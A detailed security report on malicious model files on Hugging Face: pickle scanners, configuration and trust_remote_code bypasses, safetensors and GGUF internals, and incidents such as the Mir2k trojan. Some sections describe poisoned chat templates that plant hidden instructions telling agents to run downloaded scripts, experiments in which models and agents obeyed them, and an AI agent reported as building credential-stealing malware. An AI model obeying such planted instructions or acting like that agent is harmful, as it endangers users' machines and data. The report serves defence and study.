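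DITTO caught all 92 malicious files in each of three runs and flagged an average of seven harmless files (0.7%). PickleScan also caught every malicious file it could read, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. ModelScan failed to read about a fifth of the collection. Of the files it could read, it flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones. DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the others.

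DITTO's results depend on its language model. When the team replaced DeepSeek with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from OpenAI, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. The missed files were demonstrations that ran a command only to print a message or do something similar, so missing them was less serious than it sounds. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DITTO made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide instructions to the language model in the file. DITTO still caught the attack when the team added a note telling the model to ignore all warnings, but they acknowledged that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

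Qin and colleagues did not test DITTO on the *ShadowPickle* attacks. They assumed that nobody had tampered with the user's computer before the model was loaded, which excludes the OrderedDict attack from their analysis. DITTO would probably miss that attack, because it discards steps that involve only names on PyTorch's allowlist, and OrderedDict is on the list. DITTO would at least examine the other two attacks, since they use functions not on the list.

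### Why false alarms matter so much

Malicious files are rare, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that 10 files out of 10,000 are malicious and that a scanner catches all 10. PickleScan flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, or 25.1%, in one of Qin and colleagues' tests. At that rate, it would flag about 2,500 of the 9,990 harmless files, and about one alarm in 250 would be real. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would be about 70 false alarms, and one alarm in eight would be real.

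More generally, let *p* be the share of files that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious files that the scanner catches, and *f* the share of harmless files that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is much smaller than *f*, this is close to *ps*/*f*. Raising a scanner's catch rate from 90% to 100% therefore makes each alarm only slightly more likely to be correct, while cutting its false alarms to a tenth makes each alarm almost ten times as likely to be correct.

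The 706 files were not typical of the hub. Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 "unsafe". But its labels for other files suggest that users face a similar problem. Qin and colleagues found scan results for 8,859 pickle files in popular recent repositories. Hugging Face had labelled 2,998 of them (34%) "caution" and only 21 "unsafe", the more serious label. The team inspected those 21 by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models, which use `getattr` legitimately.

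### How many malicious models are there?

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) tried to answer this in *Models Are Codes* with a system called MalHug. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. It covered 705,991 model repositories, of which about 133,000 were empty.

MalHug first searched the files for potentially dangerous functions. It then recovered the code those functions would run and checked what the code did with its data. For example, code that collected information about the computer and sent it to an outside address would count as malicious. The researchers also reviewed the results by hand.

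They found 91 malicious models, about one in every 6,300 non-empty repositories. Of these models, 76 used pickle or a related format, and the other 15 were Keras models with a Lambda layer, which can contain the model author's own Python code. At this rate, a collection of 10,000 repositories would contain one or two malicious models, but a scanner with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would raise about 70 false alarms.

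Not all of the 91 models were attacks. Some were researchers' harmless demonstrations, which Zhao and colleagues put in a separate category. The count also includes models from star23, the account that warned people not to download its files. But MalHug also found some plainly criminal code. A script in the dataset repository Besthpz/best stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser and sent them to a remote server. It was one of nine malicious dataset scripts that Zhao and colleagues counted separately from the models.

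Other counts are hard to compare with this one. JFrog's figure of about 100 in early 2024 covered only models with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about a fifth of the models JFrog flagged opened a reverse shell. JFrog and MalHug searched the same hub at around the same time, so their counts probably include many of the same models. Pradhan and colleagues cite a study in which ModelTracer found 14 malicious models among 12,793, or about one in 900. That rate is much higher than MalHug's, but the sample was far smaller.

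The headline number in Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* is the number of models its scanner had checked, not the number of attacks. Protect AI looks for a wider range of problems than the academic studies do, including archives that can write files to the wrong place when unpacked, so its warnings cannot be added to counts of malicious pickle files.

The number of files flagged as unsafe is a poor guide to the number of attacks, because a flag usually means only that a file could do something dangerous. MalHug's first search found 3,775 uses of `getattr` in models, none of them malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious", and JFrog complains about how many false alarms the hub's other scanners raise. Even researchers' collections of known attacks contain mistakes. Qin and colleagues found that one of the supposedly malicious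 models used to test PickleBall was a harmless model that detects the mood of tweets.

These counts may also understate the true number of attacks. MalHug started from a list of dangerous functions, and most of PickleCloak's gadgets were not on any list in 2024, so it would have missed files that used them. Scanners also leave some files unchecked. Of the files Qin and colleagues examined, 685 pickles had no valid scan result on Hugging Face. The team found nothing malicious in those either, but a user browsing the site would not have known that. Hubs also delete malicious models when someone reports them, as Hugging Face did with the nullifAI models, so later counts will miss any already deleted.

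## The Transformers flaw of 2026: code that runs from a model's configuration

A repository with safetensors weights and no pickle files can still run code on the machine that loads it, through the configuration file, config.json. Hugging Face designed one way to do this, and flaws in loading software have created others.

### The designed route: auto_map

A publisher whose model needs its own Python code uploads that code with the weights and adds an entry called `auto_map` to config.json, as Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains. The entry specifies which class in the publisher's files the Transformers library should use for each task. When someone loads the model, the library fetches the file containing that class and imports it. Importing a Python file runs it, so a command in that file runs before the library has read any weights.

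The `trust_remote_code` setting that permits this is False by default, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Turning it on lets any code in the publisher's files run with all the user's permissions. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) points out that users trust the hub and its default settings, the hub's operators trust publishers to follow safe practices, and publishers expect the hub to check and isolate code.

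Many companies forbid their staff to turn the setting on, and treat a model as safe to load if it works without it.

### A field that fetched a program

In February 2026 the company Pluto Security reported a flaw that let config.json run code even with the setting off. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-4372 in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* traces the flaw through the library's code.

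When Transformers reads config.json, it builds a Python object to hold the settings. It used to handle a few known fields first, then copy every other field onto the object without checking the names. But the object also has internal fields, which programmers mark with a leading underscore and do not expect outsiders to set.

The configuration field `_attn_implementation_internal` determines which version of attention the model uses. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Programmers write fast versions of it, called kernels, for particular graphics processors, and since March 2025 they have been able to share kernels on Hugging Face as Python packages. If the field contained text in the form owner/name, Transformers treated it as the address of a kernel repository. It passed the address to a helper package, also called kernels, which downloaded the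 code and imported it. Nothing in this process checked `trust_remote_code`, and the user saw no warning.

An attacker therefore needed two repositories. The first held a malicious package, and the second looked like an ordinary language model except for one extra line in its config.json that named the first. In Pluto Security's demonstration, the package read the test user's cloud and login keys and contacted an outside website. The model then finished loading as usual.

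A scanner that examined only the model's repository would have found no code. Pinning the model would not have helped much either, because it keeps the line in the configuration from changing, but the attacker could still change the code in the other repository.

The library's developers had seen part of the danger. Their code removed the internal field when saving a configuration and overwrote the public version of the same setting when loading one. But it did not check the internal field on loading, the only step that mattered for an attack.

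*A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) had already warned that some fields in configuration files point to files, websites or other repositories. It proposed a tool, ConfigScan, that looks for such fields. One of its checks compares the repository named in the `_name_or_path` field with the repository the file came from. A mismatch may mean that the file sends users to someone else's model, but a legitimate model adapted from another can also keep the old name. A tool that looks for fields known to be risky would have missed `_attn_implementation_internal` until someone worked out what it did.

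### Who was exposed, and for how long

The flaw affected Transformers versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional kernels package. Version 4.56.0 came out on 29 August 2025 and the fixed version, 5.3.0, on 4 March 2026, 187 days later. *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. The narrower range comes from Pluto Security and is probably right, since Pluto identified the code change that introduced the flaw.

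The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads during those months, but this figure greatly overstates the exposure. The kernels package, which the attack requires, had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% as many. Downloads also outnumber machines, because automated systems install the same software repeatedly. Pluto Security argues that requiring kernels concentrated the risk instead of reducing it, because the package is most useful on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable data and access keys. That is plausible, but its further claim that every such server has the package by default seems inconsistent with only 1.7 million downloads.

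Pluto Security reported no real attack that used the flaw. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-4372* lists an EPSS score of 0.001, a statistical estimate of about a 0.1% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. An attack would have left few traces, so the lack of reports is not strong evidence that none took place. Users can check by searching their downloaded configuration files for the field's name, which should not appear in them.

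Hugging Face fixed the flaw in two ways. The library now skips two internal fields when it copies settings from config.json, and it loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's own kernels-community account only if the user has set `trust_remote_code=True`. The second change matters more. The first blocks only those two fields, and Pluto Security warns that it will fail if another internal field turns out to be dangerous. An attacker who found such a field would still need the user's consent to load a kernel from outside kernels-community.

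The fix came nine days after the first report to huntr, a bug bounty site, even though an automated system there had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. Telling users took much longer. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a list of routine kernel fixes, without saying what an attacker could do with it, and the public CVE entry appeared only on 24 May. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still had 7 to 8 million downloads a week, about 23% of the total.

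### Diffusers: a check in the wrong place

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, also has a `trust_remote_code` setting. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 27 July 2026) describes several ways to bypass it. Zaban and Shani's company, Zafran, had found two of the flaws, and a GitHub user called Vancir had reported three variants that share a third CVE number. All three CVEs have high severity scores, from 7.5 to 8.8 (Mascellino, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, 2026).

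They arose because the function that downloaded a repository checked it for custom code, but a different function imported that code later. An attacker only had to make the second function find code that the first had missed.

The simplest case was a text-handling error. A user can give Diffusers the name of a custom pipeline, the code that coordinates the parts of an image generator. If the user gives no name, Python stores the value None. The checking function treated this as "no custom code", while the loading function added ".py" to the value and looked for a file called None.py. If the repository contained one, the library ran it, even though the configuration showed nothing unusual.

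Another flaw depended on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. Each request got the newest version unless the user had pinned one. A publisher could therefore get custom code past the check by changing the configuration between the two requests, which were only about 0.3 seconds apart. Zaban and Shani suggest that the owner of a popular model could make the change repeatedly until it fell between someone's two requests. If 10,000 people a day downloaded the model for the first time, the owner would need nearly 30 changes, on average, to catch one of them. Anyone who began a download while the altered configuration was up would get the library's usual refusal, which could expose the attack.

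Vancir's variants avoided the check. In one, the user loaded a model from one repository and a pipeline from another, and the library checked only the first for custom code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains that any path that bypassed the download function also bypassed the check. A user who downloaded a repository, inspected it and then loaded it from disk therefore had less protection than one who loaded it straight from the hub.

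Hugging Face had already fixed all of this in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April. According to GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026), the check is now in the function that all custom code must pass through, whether it comes from the hub or a local folder.

Zaban and Shani found a related timing flaw in Transformers. It affects people who have agreed to run a model's code. In some cases the library fetches the configuration from one version of the repository and the code from a newer one, so a publisher can swap the code between the two fetches. The library prints a warning but runs the new code. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, and Zaban and Shani do not mention a fix. Pinning the model to a commit hash, which Hugging Face already recommends for custom models, prevents the swap.

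### Text that names something to run

These flaws have a common cause, which is also found well beyond Hugging Face's own libraries. A loader treats text written by the publisher as the name of something to run. Pickle does the same with the function names in its files. A configuration file is only text and is harmless to read, but it becomes dangerous when the loader looks up a name in it and calls whatever it finds.

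In January 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three more libraries with this problem: Nvidia's NeMo, whose uses include speech recognition; Salesforce's Uni2TS, for forecasting trends in data; and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three used a tool called Hydra to rebuild parts of a model from its settings. Hydra's `instantiate()` function reads a name and some arguments, then calls the object with that name using those arguments. The libraries' developers meant it to build parts of their own models, and seem to have overlooked that it would call any Python function, including those that run text as code.

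Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors weights. An attacker could put the malicious text in config.json for Uni2TS, and in either config.json or the safetensors file's metadata for FlexTok. FlexTok decoded this metadata with a Python function that does not run code, but then passed the result to Hydra, which did run it.

NeMo was the most widely used of the three libraries. Hugging Face had more than 700 models in NeMo's format, and the flaw in NeMo had probably existed since 2020. Unit 42 told the developers about the flaws in April 2025, and all three libraries had fixes before Unit 42 published its findings. By December 2025, it had found no malicious model that used the flaws.

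Checking a function's name alone does not reliably block dangerous code. Hydra's developers added a denylist of dangerous functions and warned that it was incomplete. A Python module also gives access to the modules it has imported, so the same function can have many names, and a list of exact matches will miss most of them. An allowlist that accepted any name beginning with "nemo" would have the same weakness. NeMo's fix therefore checks the start of the name, then finds the object and checks what it is and which module it comes from. A name that starts with "nemo" but leads to Python's operating system functions fails the second check.

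The three libraries are unlikely to be the last ones affected. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way.

### Keras and its safe mode

Keras, the model-building library whose Lambda layers can contain the model author's own code, has been repaired several times. Its developers first added a safe mode, on by default, that refuses to load a Lambda layer that contains code. JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) showed that a Lambda layer without code could still name a function already on the victim's machine, and Keras would call it while loading the model. The researcher Peng Zhou found the same flaw independently.

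Keras always passed a tensor as the function's first argument, which prevented attackers from calling most dangerous functions directly. JFrog got around this with a function from Python's standard library that takes another function and applies it to each item in a list.

Keras 3.9, released on 4 March 2025, limited the names to functions in its own packages. But one of those functions downloads a file from the internet into any folder the caller chooses. An attacker could use it to add their own key to the list of keys accepted for logging in to the victim's machine. OSV's *CVE-2025-8747* (2025) lists versions up to 3.10.0 as vulnerable to a bypass of safe mode, and OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* attributes the bypass to this kind of reuse of Keras's own functions.

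Two more flaws, both in Keras, became public in September 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes how a model's config.json could call the Keras function that turns safe mode off. Keras would then accept a Lambda layer with code from the same file. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9905* (2025) records that Keras ignored safe mode for models in its older .h5 format, much as PyTorch's restricted loader had failed on old tar files.

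### The fake models of November 2026

Most of these flaws are known only from researchers' demonstrations. But on 24 November 2026, JFrog found someone stealing credentials through `auto_map`, the intended way for a model's configuration to run code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings.

A new account had published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The model had no real weights, and its `auto_map` entry pointed to Python files that collected passwords and access keys from the user's machine. To reach people who left `trust_remote_code` off, the attacker had also added the same payload in two pickle files and a malicious chat template, but current versions of PyTorch and Transformers block both.

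The payload uploaded the stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, using an access token stored in the code. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers might not notice the upload, because a machine that loads models regularly contacts Hugging Face.

The payload ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the same machine that had uploaded the model. JFrog concluded with high confidence that this was a test by the model's creator, an AI agent called ARTEX that was built to attack computer systems and ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The test published the agent's secrets, including its OpenAI key, a database password and its list of tasks. These secrets showed that the agent was also running a phishing server. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

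The account then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after publishing the first model, it published another, mistral-7b-utterance, with no weight files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. The code checked for settings and folders that suggest the attacker was targeting one particular model-serving platform.

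Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no real victim, and the two repositories set up to receive stolen data were empty.

ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not to upload to it. This would have stopped the payload from sending anything out, although the code would still have run.

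## The Mir2k models: safetensors, GGUF and what a data-only format prevents

In late November 2026, a new Hugging Face account called Mir2k published two language models containing a Windows trojan that gives its operator remote control of the victim's machine. The trojan started only if the user ran a command that the model printed at the top of its replies. Loading the models did not start it, because they were GGUF files, which hold data and no Python code. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 27 November 2026) describes this attack and a second one aimed at AI agents.

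Safetensors and GGUF both remove the main danger of pickle, which is that just opening a file can run code. They differ in what else a file can contain.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first 8 bytes give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common notation for structured data, and lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers.

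Suppose a tensor called "test" has two rows and two columns and contains 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the tensor takes 16. Its header is 60 characters long:

`{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

The offsets count from the start of the third part. The second offset is the position just after the tensor's last byte, so this tensor occupies bytes 0 to 15 of that part. The whole file is 84 bytes long:

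| Position in file | Bytes (hexadecimal) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | 3C 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 | The header is 60 bytes long |
| 8–67 | (the text above) | The header |
| 68–71 | 00 00 80 3F | 1, first row |
| 72–75 | 00 00 00 40 | 2, first row |
| 76–79 | 00 00 40 40 | 3, second row |
| 80–83 | 00 00 80 40 | 4, second row |

Hugging Face's own software adds spaces to the header until its length is a multiple of 8, so its version of this file would be 88 bytes long.

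The loader in Hugging Face's *safetensors/tensor.rs* checks all of this before it returns any tensor. It rejects a header that is longer than 100 million bytes or would run past the end of the file. It then goes through the tensors in order of position and checks that the first starts at 0 and each later one starts where the previous one ended, so tensors can't overlap or leave gaps.

The loader also calculates each tensor's size from its shape and number type, and checks it against the offsets. Here, 2 × 2 × 32 bits is 128 bits, or 16 bytes, which matches. If the multiplication gives a number too large for the computer to store, the loader rejects the file instead of continuing with a wrong result. Finally, it checks that the three parts add up to the file's size, which in the example is 8 + 60 + 16 = 84 bytes. If someone adds a single byte to the end, the loader rejects the file.

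The loader never looks up or calls a function. The header can include free text under `__metadata__`, but this is harmless unless other software acts on it, as FlexTok did.

Other programs that read safetensors files have to make the same checks. A bug report on Hugging Face, *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, describes an independent reader written in C that did not. The header of the report's 75-byte test file describes a tensor of a million numbers, which would need 4 million bytes, but the offsets cover only 4 bytes. The function that fetches a tensor's data checked only where the tensor started, so a program that relied on the shape would read far beyond the file's contents. Hugging Face's loader would reject this file because the tensor's size does not match its offsets.

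### The 2023 audit and what followed

Early versions of Hugging Face's loader did not compare the total with the file's size. Two consultants from the security company Trail of Bits found this in March 2023, during a week-long review of the library for Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and the image-generation company Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten findings, none of high severity.

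The audit's most important finding was that anyone could append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. An attacker could add a second model in Keras format, so that some programs would load the original model and others would load the added one. A company might then test one model and deploy another. The audit report demonstrated the trick, since its PDF was also a valid ZIP archive containing four such files.

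The auditors also found that a script for converting PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors loaded the original file without restricting pickle, so converting a malicious checkpoint would run its code. Converting a stranger's pickle file therefore requires the same precautions as loading it.

EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and that the developers had fixed the problem with appended data. The format now also forbids two entries with the same name, which JSON readers had handled inconsistently. The developers did not adopt the auditors' suggestion to abandon JSON.

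Safetensors has since become the default format on Hugging Face. It moved to the PyTorch Foundation on 8 April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says that the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, although two Hugging Face employees still lead the work. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face should therefore not give Nvidia ownership of the format. The developers are working with the PyTorch team on using safetensors inside PyTorch.

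### Why GGUF carries more than weights

A GGUF file begins with a short header that gives the format's version and the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata comes next and includes the model's architecture, its tokenizer and its chat template. A table then lists the tensors and their positions. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file.

Programs such as llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio can run a model from a single GGUF file, without Python or a folder of separate settings. The weights are usually quantized, meaning stored with fewer bits each, which makes the file 50–75% smaller, according to *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025). Developers of new models tend to release only the full-size weights and leave quantization to volunteers. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had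 more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

An attacker can still use a data-only file to exploit a mistake in the program that reads it. Much of the software that reads GGUF is written in C or C++, which do not automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. In March 2024 the data company Databricks reported several such flaws in the GGUF reader that llama.cpp uses. In one, a count in the file could be so large that the reader's multiplication overflowed. The reader then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it, which an attacker can sometimes use to run code. The developers fixed these flaws. The main safetensors library is written in Rust, a language that prevents most such errors.

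The chat template caused a different problem in llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python. Templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language for assembling text. The package ran them without restrictions, so a malicious template could use Python to run commands on the user's machine. Version 0.2.72 fixed this in May 2024. Programs written in C++ run templates in a limited engine that doesn't use Python.

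### How a poisoned template works

A template can do harm without escaping from its engine. An ordinary template marks who is speaking and can also add its own text, such as a description of the tools a model may use. A poisoned template adds an instruction that never appears in the chat window. The model receives it as a system message, where developers put their instructions, and models are trained to prioritize those over the user's.

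Fogel and Cohen's team studied templates that do this only when a trigger phrase appears. Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the original template produces from a conversation *m*, let *p* be the hidden instruction, and let *t* be the trigger. The poisoned template then produces

*T*′(*m*) = *p* followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains *t*;
*T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise.

Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as before. This backdoor leaves the weights unchanged, unlike attacks that hide altered behaviour in the weights.

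Safetensors offers no protection against malicious chat templates. In a safetensors repository, the template is in a separate file, usually `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, which the safetensors loader never opens. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes an attack that adds instructions to the template in a model's tokenizer files, so the attack does not depend on GGUF.

### Mir2k: a trojan first, the trigger later

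Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Twelve were empty and named after models people expected soon, such as Qwen4-27B. The other two offered "uncensored" models, which do not refuse harmful requests. Such models have a large audience. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models with such labels on Hugging Face in July. They rarely come from the original developer, so an unfamiliar account offering one does not look odd.

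Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with normal templates. Each file already contained the trojan, called ollie, after the last tensor. GGUF programs read only the parts of the file that the table lists, so the models worked normally and nobody saw a warning. One file had about half a megabyte of filler after the trojan, enough to defeat a scanner that checks only the end of a file. The trojan in the other file was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs look for.

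On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates with new ones containing a message in French that told the model to begin every answer with a line for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. A user who ran this line would extract the trojan from the model file and start it. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mir2k changed the templates again about nine hours later. The previous version looked for the model in one particular download folder, while the new one searched all of the user's files.

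Once running, ollie could steal passwords saved in Chrome, Edge and Brave, except those protected by Chrome's newest encryption. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets, recorded keystrokes, took pictures with the webcam and mined cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that ollie marks itself as essential to the system, so stopping it crashes Windows.

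The attack was easy to notice because the same strange command appeared above every answer. People who had downloaded the models before 26 November, or had pinned an earlier version, never saw the command, but they still had the trojan on their disks.

A safetensors loader would have refused both files because of the extra bytes at the end. This protection is limited because the loader does not check what a tensor's numbers mean, so an attacker could store a program as a tensor. Düzgün points to EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights. In all these cases, the hidden program does nothing until someone extracts and runs it. Mir2k used the template to get the user to do that.

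### timdedid: instructions for coding agents

The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, for people interested in cybersecurity. These files had no trojan. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with PowerShell access to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window.

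The trigger is so common that most users would set it off within a few questions. A person chatting with the model would not be harmed, because a model without tools cannot run anything. With an agent, the result depended on whether the model followed the instruction and whether the software let it run commands without the user's approval. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

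### How many people were affected?

Düzgün's scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November, of which 226,310 had GGUF files. It parsed 572,184 chat templates and found five malicious repositories, or about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. The scan is one researcher's work and covers only models that were online that day, and nobody has measured how many poisoned templates its rules would miss.

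The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, 1,946 of them from Mir2k. In the title of Düzgün's report these are "2400+ Victims", but Düzgün acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. People who downloaded a Mir2k model were infected only if they also ran the command, and nobody knows whether anyone did.

All five repositories were still online when Düzgün published the report. Hugging Face had disabled them by 28 November, when Faisal reported 2,807 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the removal the next day but found that Ollama's public library still offered a copy of a timdedid model, with 173 downloads. The copy's SHA-256 hash matched that of the malicious file, so KIberblick could identify it without downloading it.

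### Testing template backdoors on 18 models

The November attacks gave little evidence of how reliably a model follows a hidden instruction. Fogel, Cohen and their colleagues at Pillar Security and Fujitsu had measured this on 18 open models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters.

They tested each model with the original and the poisoned template, and tested each template with and without the trigger. This separates the backdoor's effect from any effect of the trigger phrase. In the first experiment, each model answered 500 factual questions in each of these four conditions. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. The table shows the share of correct answers from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

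| Template | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Poisoned | 95.8% | 7.2% |

Across all 18 models, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. For example, Llama gave Sydney as the capital of Australia.

Larger models in the same family followed the instructions more reliably. With the trigger, accuracy was 19.2% for the smallest Llama model and 0.2% for the largest, and the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families showed the same trend. But Qwen3-4B still answered 67.6% of the questions correctly. The team did not test the 1.7-billion-parameter model that timdedid used.

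In the second experiment, the hidden instruction was to include a particular web address in answers. The models did so in about 90% of cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address in any of the other three conditions.

The team repeated the tests with three of the models on four inference engines (the programs that run a model): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy with the trigger was between 2% and 10% on all four engines. This is expected because each engine runs the template in the file and passes the result to the model.

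Results for agents were less consistent. In AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks for testing whether attackers can hijack agents, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's task in 69% of attempts, Mistral-8B in 61% and Qwen3-8B in 19%. These rates are not quite comparable, because the hidden instructions for GPT-OSS and Mistral spelled out the exact action to take and Qwen's did not. In a second set of tasks, the rates were 34% for GPT-OSS, 83% for Mistral and 16% for Qwen, but GPT-OSS chose the attacker's tool 17% of the time even with a clean template.

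Fogel and colleagues also tried two complete systems. A shopping agent sent made-up card details to the researchers' server in all four trials that reached the checkout page. A coding agent added an attacker's script to a website when the user asked it to "make it production ready". The existing defences they tested did little, since most are designed to catch instructions in the web pages and emails an agent reads. One defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

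### Checking a template before use

Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded as a test. Users who read the template on the model's web page could also miss a poisoned file. Fogel found in 2025 that the page showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean file first and a poisoned one after it. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue, not a vulnerability. LM Studio's developers replied that users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

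A user can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it with the one in the original developer's repository. Fogel and colleagues published a tool for this, but warn that many harmless templates also differ from the original because people adapt them to their own needs. A hub could probably still review every template, since the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct ones. Reviewers could check each of these once and then look only at new ones.

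Automatic scanning for suspicious patterns is less reliable. The team proposed looking for templates that go through the messages, check the user's text for a particular phrase and then insert a system instruction. An attacker can disguise these steps, and Mir2k's templates did not need to check for a phrase because they added their instruction to every conversation.

The safest choice is to ignore the template in the file. Llama.cpp, for example, lets the user supply a reviewed one with the `--chat-template-file` option. This would have stopped both attacks, although Mir2k's trojan would have remained in the file. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, looks for extra data of this kind by working out where the last tensor ends, much as the safetensors loader does, and can rebuild the file without it. Programs that load GGUF files could make the same check each time.

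For agents, ThreatRoundup recommends allowing command access only on a disposable virtual machine that has none of the user's real accounts on it.

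## Fake Qwen2 models and reused names: impersonation on model hubs

In October 2026 Pluto Security reported that someone was using Hugging Face to mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. It had found 31 malicious repositories, which seven accounts had published since September. The attacker passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's language model. Antipov (2026) puts the repositories' combined downloads at more than 32,000 in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, a Russian summary of Pluto's findings.

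Nearly nine-tenths of those downloads came from one repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, which had 28,412 by 28 October. It contained only a script, with no neural network. The script installed a miner, a program that uses a computer's processors to earn cryptocurrency. It disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed any rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which servers often run such software, and take over the server.

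The attacker targeted people who run models on their own graphics processors with Xinference or GPUStack, two programs for serving models. Loading a fake model with `trust_remote_code` enabled ran the script before the software looked for any weights. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners on Hugging Face did not flag the script because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and it was ordinary Python code in a place where the hub allows it.

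Pluto Security found the first wave because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese hub, removed the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. By 31 October, when Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under the account htt0118 was still available.

The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, or less than 18 cents for each download of qwen2-tiny. Most downloads therefore probably led to little or no mining, and Pluto Security warned against counting each download as an infected server. It saw nine machines, apparently in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Comments in the code and the location of the control servers suggest that the attacker speaks Chinese, but nobody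 has identified them.

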